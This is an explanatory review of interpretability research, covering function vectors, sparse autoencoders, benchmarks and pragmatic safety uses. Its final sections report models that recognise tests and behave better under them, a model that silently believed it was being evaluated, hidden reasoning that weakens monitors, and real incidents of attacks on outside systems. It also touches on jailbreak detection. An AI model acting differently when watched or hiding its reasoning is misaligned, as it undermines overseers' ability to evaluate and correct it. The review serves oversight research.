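Function Vectors tested whether a function vector works only by making certain words more likely, such as the names of capitals. It compared the real vectors with substitutes built to favour the same top 100 words. The substitute reached 58% accuracy on capitals, compared with 83% for the real vector, and 5% on antonyms, compared with 48%. So most function vectors must contain more than a short list of likely answers. The vectors also had much less effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger further computation in the layers that follow.

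### Adding and subtracting tasks

If a function vector is a sum of separate parts, it should be possible to build new tasks by arithmetic. Todd and colleagues tried this with tasks on lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". Copying the first item gives "Italy", copying the last gives "France", and naming the capital of the first gives "Rome". They combined the three vectors like this:

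last capital = last copy + first capital − first copy

Suppose each vector is the sum of a part that selects an item and a part that specifies the operation on it. The right-hand side is then (last + copy) + (first + capital) − (first + copy). The "first" and "copy" parts cancel, leaving last + capital. For the example list, the answer should be "Paris".

GPT-J reached an accuracy of 60% with the combined vector, compared with 15% with the vector extracted directly from examples of the task and 32% with ten examples in the prompt. These tests included all questions, even those the model got wrong when given examples.

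But the same arithmetic failed for translating the last word of a list into French. The combined vector reached 6%, against 16% for the direct vector and 45% for ten examples. Some tasks could therefore be split into parts, but the arithmetic had to be tested on each one.

### Task vectors

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) reported a very similar finding in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, posted on the same day as Todd and colleagues' paper. They took the whole residual-stream vector at the last token of a prompt with examples, rather than searching for heads, and used it to replace the corresponding vector in a prompt without examples. They extracted the vector using a dummy question so that it wouldn't contain information about the real one. Across 18 tasks, the model kept around 80–90% of the accuracy it had when the prompt included examples.

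Function Vectors also found that inserting the vector for one task can override examples of another. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet and the vector came from converting letters to capitals, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

*Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (Yanaka and Yamamoto, 2026) suggests a reason why task vectors work better than function vectors in later layers. A task vector replaces the existing vector, which may help by removing what earlier layers have computed, whereas a function vector is added to it.

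### Which heads matter?

Before 2023, the usual explanation of in-context learning was induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared them with function-vector heads in 12 models by disabling the top heads of one kind while leaving those of the other intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, whereas disabling function-vector heads reduced it a lot.

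That result is partly expected, because researchers identify function-vector heads by how much they help with such tasks. But Yin and Steinhardt chose the heads on one set of tasks and measured accuracy on another, so the selection method does not fully explain the result. They also found that many function-vector heads begin training as induction heads and change later, but found no function-vector heads that became induction heads.

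*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides these heads into "writers" and "cancellers". *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) selects heads by how far their outputs depart from what average attention patterns would predict. The resulting vectors work about as well as those from the causal search, and the selection takes a single run of the model.

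### Is there one vector per task?

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether every suitable prompt for a task such as "give the opposite" activates the same internal representation, as the 2023 results seem to suggest. They extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples. Both kinds worked, but they came from mostly different heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, only four were the same in Llama 3.1 8B and seven in Llama 3.2 3B. Adding both vectors usually helped more than adding either one, although in some models adding the same vector twice did about as well.

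Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that two function vectors for the same concept are nearly perpendicular when one comes from open-ended examples and the other from multiple-choice questions. They also built "concept vectors" from attention heads whose outputs are similar for the same concept in any format.

In one test, researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed English opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model assigned "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most when the researchers added an antonym vector.

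| Examples behind the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 (apparently the starts of *sucré* and *doux*) | "sweet" +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 points |

The function vector thus carries the format of its examples along with the task. The concept vector is more consistent, but it generally has weaker effects when the formats match and very little effect on prompts without examples. In all four models tested, the two kinds of vector shared none of their top five heads. The heads that best represent a concept in the abstract apparently differ from those that most cause the model to use it in its output.

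*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt. If so, it may be closer to a blend of examples than a general rule, which would fit this dependence on format.

### Where is the task information, and when does it fail?

In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked at other positions in the prompt. In Google's Gemma 3 models, a simple classifier could identify the task almost perfectly from any of the formatting tokens they examined. But for most tasks, only the vector from the token just before the answer could make the model perform the task in a new prompt.

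The effect was also often short-lived. When a task consisted of several different subtasks, the vector usually helped with only the first. On two counting tasks, it recovered less than half the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples, perhaps because counting needs intermediate results that a single vector does not hold.

Yanaka and Yamamoto found a similar limit with negation. With function vectors, GPT-J picked out the negating word in a sentence about 90% of the time, and the newer Qwen3-4B did so about 80% of the time. Accuracy fell to between 0% and 50% when the models had to identify the part of the sentence that the word negates. As in the 2023 tests, these figures include only questions that the models could answer when given ten examples.

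## How was the work received, and which approach proved more useful?

When Anthropic announced Towards Monosemanticity, it said that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science". Bricken and colleagues estimated that, for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, an autoencoder with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters and could cost more to train than the language model itself. Anthropic overcame much of this obstacle within eight months. It took longer to learn that, for many purposes, the features were no more useful than simpler tools.

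### First reactions

Technology sites covered the announcement within days. Simon Willison (2023) wrote in a blog post, *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that Anthropic "appear to have made a major breakthrough". Slashdot reposted part of the announcement under the same title. One Slashdot reader objected that the interactions between components often matter more than the components themselves. Academic critics later made this argument at length.

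SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic announces key breakthrough in understanding behavior of artificial neural networks* (2023) wrongly placed the features "within each neuron", when a feature is a direction across many neurons. It also called the features largely universal across AI models, although the evidence came from two training runs of one small model. It did quote an analyst, Holger Mueller, who noted that nobody had yet scaled the approach up.

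In late November the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) gave a much fuller explanation in *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. He described superposition as a small network simulating a bigger one whose neurons are the features. His main example was a feature for the word "God", which makes "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely as the next token. Alexander guessed that the model had too few neurons to keep God apart from Godzilla, and pointed to a feature for "the" in mathematical text that splits into narrower ones. But in that example only the dictionary of features grew, from 512 to 16,384, while the language model stayed the same.

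Alexander also raised a problem that more computing power doesn't solve. People would need an AI to read millions of features for them, and that AI could give false answers if it were itself plotting something.

### Features or representations?

Zou and colleagues had argued for starting with patterns of activity across whole populations of neurons rather than with the connections between individual neurons. They borrowed this contrast from neuroscience, where some researchers explain cognition the first way and others the second. They thought the population view suited high-level phenomena such as honesty better, and that circuits, the connections through which particular components do a task, could not explain a whole network.

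Hendrycks, who co-wrote Representation Engineering, took this further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025). He and Hiscott compare language models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking molecules. They also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out nearly everything. In their view, this includes the rare cases that no simple rule covers, which are often the dangerous ones. If a short explanation were enough, they argue, the model could have been far smaller.

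They also cite the field's record. In one test, saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly matter to a model, barely changed when researchers set whole layers of the model to random values. A 2023 study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model took months to find the components behind one task, and those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

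The argument from size is strong against a complete explanation that one person could understand, but weaker against a large catalogue of features that people search by computer. It also counts against reading vectors, because a single direction for honesty leaves out even more of the rare cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott mostly list disappointments with older methods. They cite a comparison with a simple baseline only for sparse autoencoders, and they don't compare any of these methods with representation engineering on the same task.

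Defenders of the bottom-up approach reply that a chosen direction misses whatever nobody thought to look for and does not explain how the model computes the concept. This came up in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 exchange between four researchers, including Ryan Greenblatt and Neel Nanda. Nanda expected other kinds of useful methods to exist, but wanted to check them by looking at the mechanism. The sceptical side thought a method could earn moderate trust just by being useful in many settings.

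They also disagreed about how complete an explanation has to be. A common measure is the share of a model's performance that remains when researchers replace a component with their explanation of it. The sceptics pointed out that even GPT-2 Small is most of the way to GPT-4 on this scale, so an explanation could score 90% without covering anything that makes GPT-4 a safety concern. By one participant's rough estimate, an explanation that captures less than 98% of GPT-4's performance describes a model no better than GPT-3.5.

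The defence answered that the important differences between two such models probably lie in a few places, so an explanation might cover them without reaching 99% overall. But it conceded that ruling out deception by listing every feature, the hope that had motivated the work on superposition, would need about 99.9%. The dictionaries in Towards Monosemanticity fell short of that even for a one-layer model. Greenblatt and colleagues did agree that mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful for anything outside interpretability. The sceptics wanted to see it compared with other methods on practical tasks.

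Features and reading vectors are both directions, but researchers find them in different ways. They look for features to discover what a model represents, and use reading vectors to measure and control something they have already chosen. Function vectors fall in between, because researchers choose the task in advance but also learn something about the mechanism by tying the vector to particular attention heads.

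In 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire questioned a premise that both camps share, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that neurons are legible after all. His best evidence comes from the image model InceptionV1. Earlier research on this model had helped persuade the field of superposition, and researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

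Cammarata makes a similar claim for most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters, but calls it a working hypothesis. The claim is hard to reconcile with the blind ratings in Towards Monosemanticity, where the rater could not interpret the typical neuron. But the paper studied a one-layer model, and neurons in larger models may be easier to interpret.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

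In May 2024 Anthropic reported dictionaries of features for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its commercial models. The largest had about 34 million features. Some features responded to the same thing in several languages and in images. The best known responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers fixed it at a high value, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and even described itself as the bridge. Most of the press coverage of features followed this work rather than the October 2023 papers.

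Fixing a feature at a value, or clamping it, is closely related to activation addition. The researchers rebuild the activation vector x with the new value and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, so clamping feature i at the value α gives:

x + (α − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

This adds the feature's direction dᵢ, multiplied by the difference between α and the feature's existing activation fᵢ(x). If fᵢ(x) is 2 and α is 10, the researchers add 8 times the direction.

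The method still worked on a large model. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) look back on this period with some regret in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. Researchers kept improving the trade-off between accurate reconstruction and few active features, but nobody knew how much error was acceptable or what a better score would let them do.

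### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave both kinds of method and some simple baselines the same tests. They used two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, chat models from Google. For each layer, they took 500 concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, a choice that ought to favour the autoencoders.

The first test measured how well each method detects a concept in text. For each concept, the methods that learn from labels got 144 short training examples, half of them containing the concept. The test examples included some meant to mislead, in which a related word appears in a different sense. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing gets 0.5.

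In the second test, steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions and tried to make it work the concept into its answers. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any of them is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge that ignores the instruction therefore scores zero. For methods with an adjustable strength, the researchers chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

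The table gives averages over the four layers.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with a small adapter (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tests | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
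| Zou and colleagues' PCA method | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. This simple method beat the sparse autoencoders on both tests. But AxBench offers little support for Representation Engineering, whose PCA method steered slightly worse than the autoencoders did. Wu and colleagues did not apply that method quite as Zou and colleagues recommend. They paired activations at random, so many pairs did not contrast the presence of the concept with its absence. They also left out contrast vectors and LoRRA, which had worked best on TruthfulQA.

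How well a method detected concepts was a poor guide to how well it steered. Linear probes were among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, much as Zou and colleagues had found with logistic regression. Choosing autoencoder features with labelled examples raised their detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering. The detection test may also have been rather easy, because a classifier that only counts words scored 0.914.

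Much of the autoencoders' poor performance on detection therefore came from bad labels, which a language model had written automatically. Bad labels could hurt steering too. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled features of Gemma 2 using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They looked for features that were often active in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, kept only those that a separate measure predicted would affect the model's output, and took the 50 best matches. Steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting.

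This shows that some autoencoder features steer far better than AxBench suggested. It doesn't show that every concept a user might want has a good feature, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the concepts that the dictionary captured best. They also object that prompting is an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. That is a reasonable point about what the test can show about a model's internals, but prompting is still an option for a user who just wants the model to mention baseball.

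### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, two months after AxBench, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on a task where they had expected sparse autoencoders to do well. The task was to detect harmful intent in a user's message, including when the message contains a jailbreak (text designed to get past a model's refusals). They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features would have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns than one that uses the whole activation vector, and so should cope better with new kinds of message.

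They trained probes on 4,046 messages and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Some of the messages looked harmful, but the user was only asking the model to repeat a dangerous request in capitals or list synonyms for its key words.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations was nearly perfect, even on the new kinds of message. A probe using one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and worked on similar messages, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

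A linear probe learns directly from labels, so its better results on familiar data are unsurprising. Its success on unfamiliar data is more informative. Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, and it too did significantly worse on the new messages than the probe trained on the original activations. Using only 20 features was therefore not the only problem, and the autoencoder had apparently lost information about harmful intent that the model's activations contain. The researchers note that harmful intent may be a mixture of many concepts rather than one that the model represents separately, in which case the autoencoder could be working as intended and still be the wrong tool.

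The autoencoders did help in one way, by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training messages, such as a tendency to end in brackets, which the team then removed. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. Their probes on autoencoder features also did not consistently beat ordinary baselines, even in the difficult conditions where an advantage seemed most likely.

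The DeepMind team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority, though it did not call them useless. No single result would have persuaded the researchers to do this. They were more worried that the field had found so few convincing successes after so much work.

### The turn to practical problems

In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, Nanda said his own expectations had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That December, his team set out what it now calls pragmatic interpretability, which involves choosing a problem that matters for safety, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

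Its main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% on the company's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. However, steering can have side effects, and Nanda and colleagues say it is difficult to verify that a change in behaviour comes from reduced awareness of the test.

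They still consider sparse autoencoders a powerful way to discover things nobody has thought to look for, but recommend building a dataset when there is a clear thing to study. Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to extract a hidden goal from a model trained to have one, and to find that models represent whether they know facts about a person or place. The recommendation to build a dataset fits the results on AxBench and harmful intent, where researchers had named the concept in advance and could label examples.

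Anthropic has meanwhile built tools that describe activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. The first learns to turn an activation vector into a written description, and the second learns to rebuild the vector from that description alone. As with a sparse autoencoder, researchers don't have to choose a concept first, but the intermediate step is text rather than a list of active features.

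During a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the vector, not directly for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods.

A second tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers. It uses a matrix that describes how small changes in a layer's activations affect later activations, averaged over many token positions. In October 2026 Anthropic described an improved version that mostly discards the groups of activations that give noisy readings. It still uses one linear map per layer, so it also relies on directions.

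In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Jack Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Towards Monosemanticity was part of that programme. The team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes what models are doing at other levels of abstraction.

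One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on what a model writes. Another is that, after a series of real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems, investigators needed to know what a model had been "thinking" when it acted. Researchers have also found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but they are having more success translating activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.
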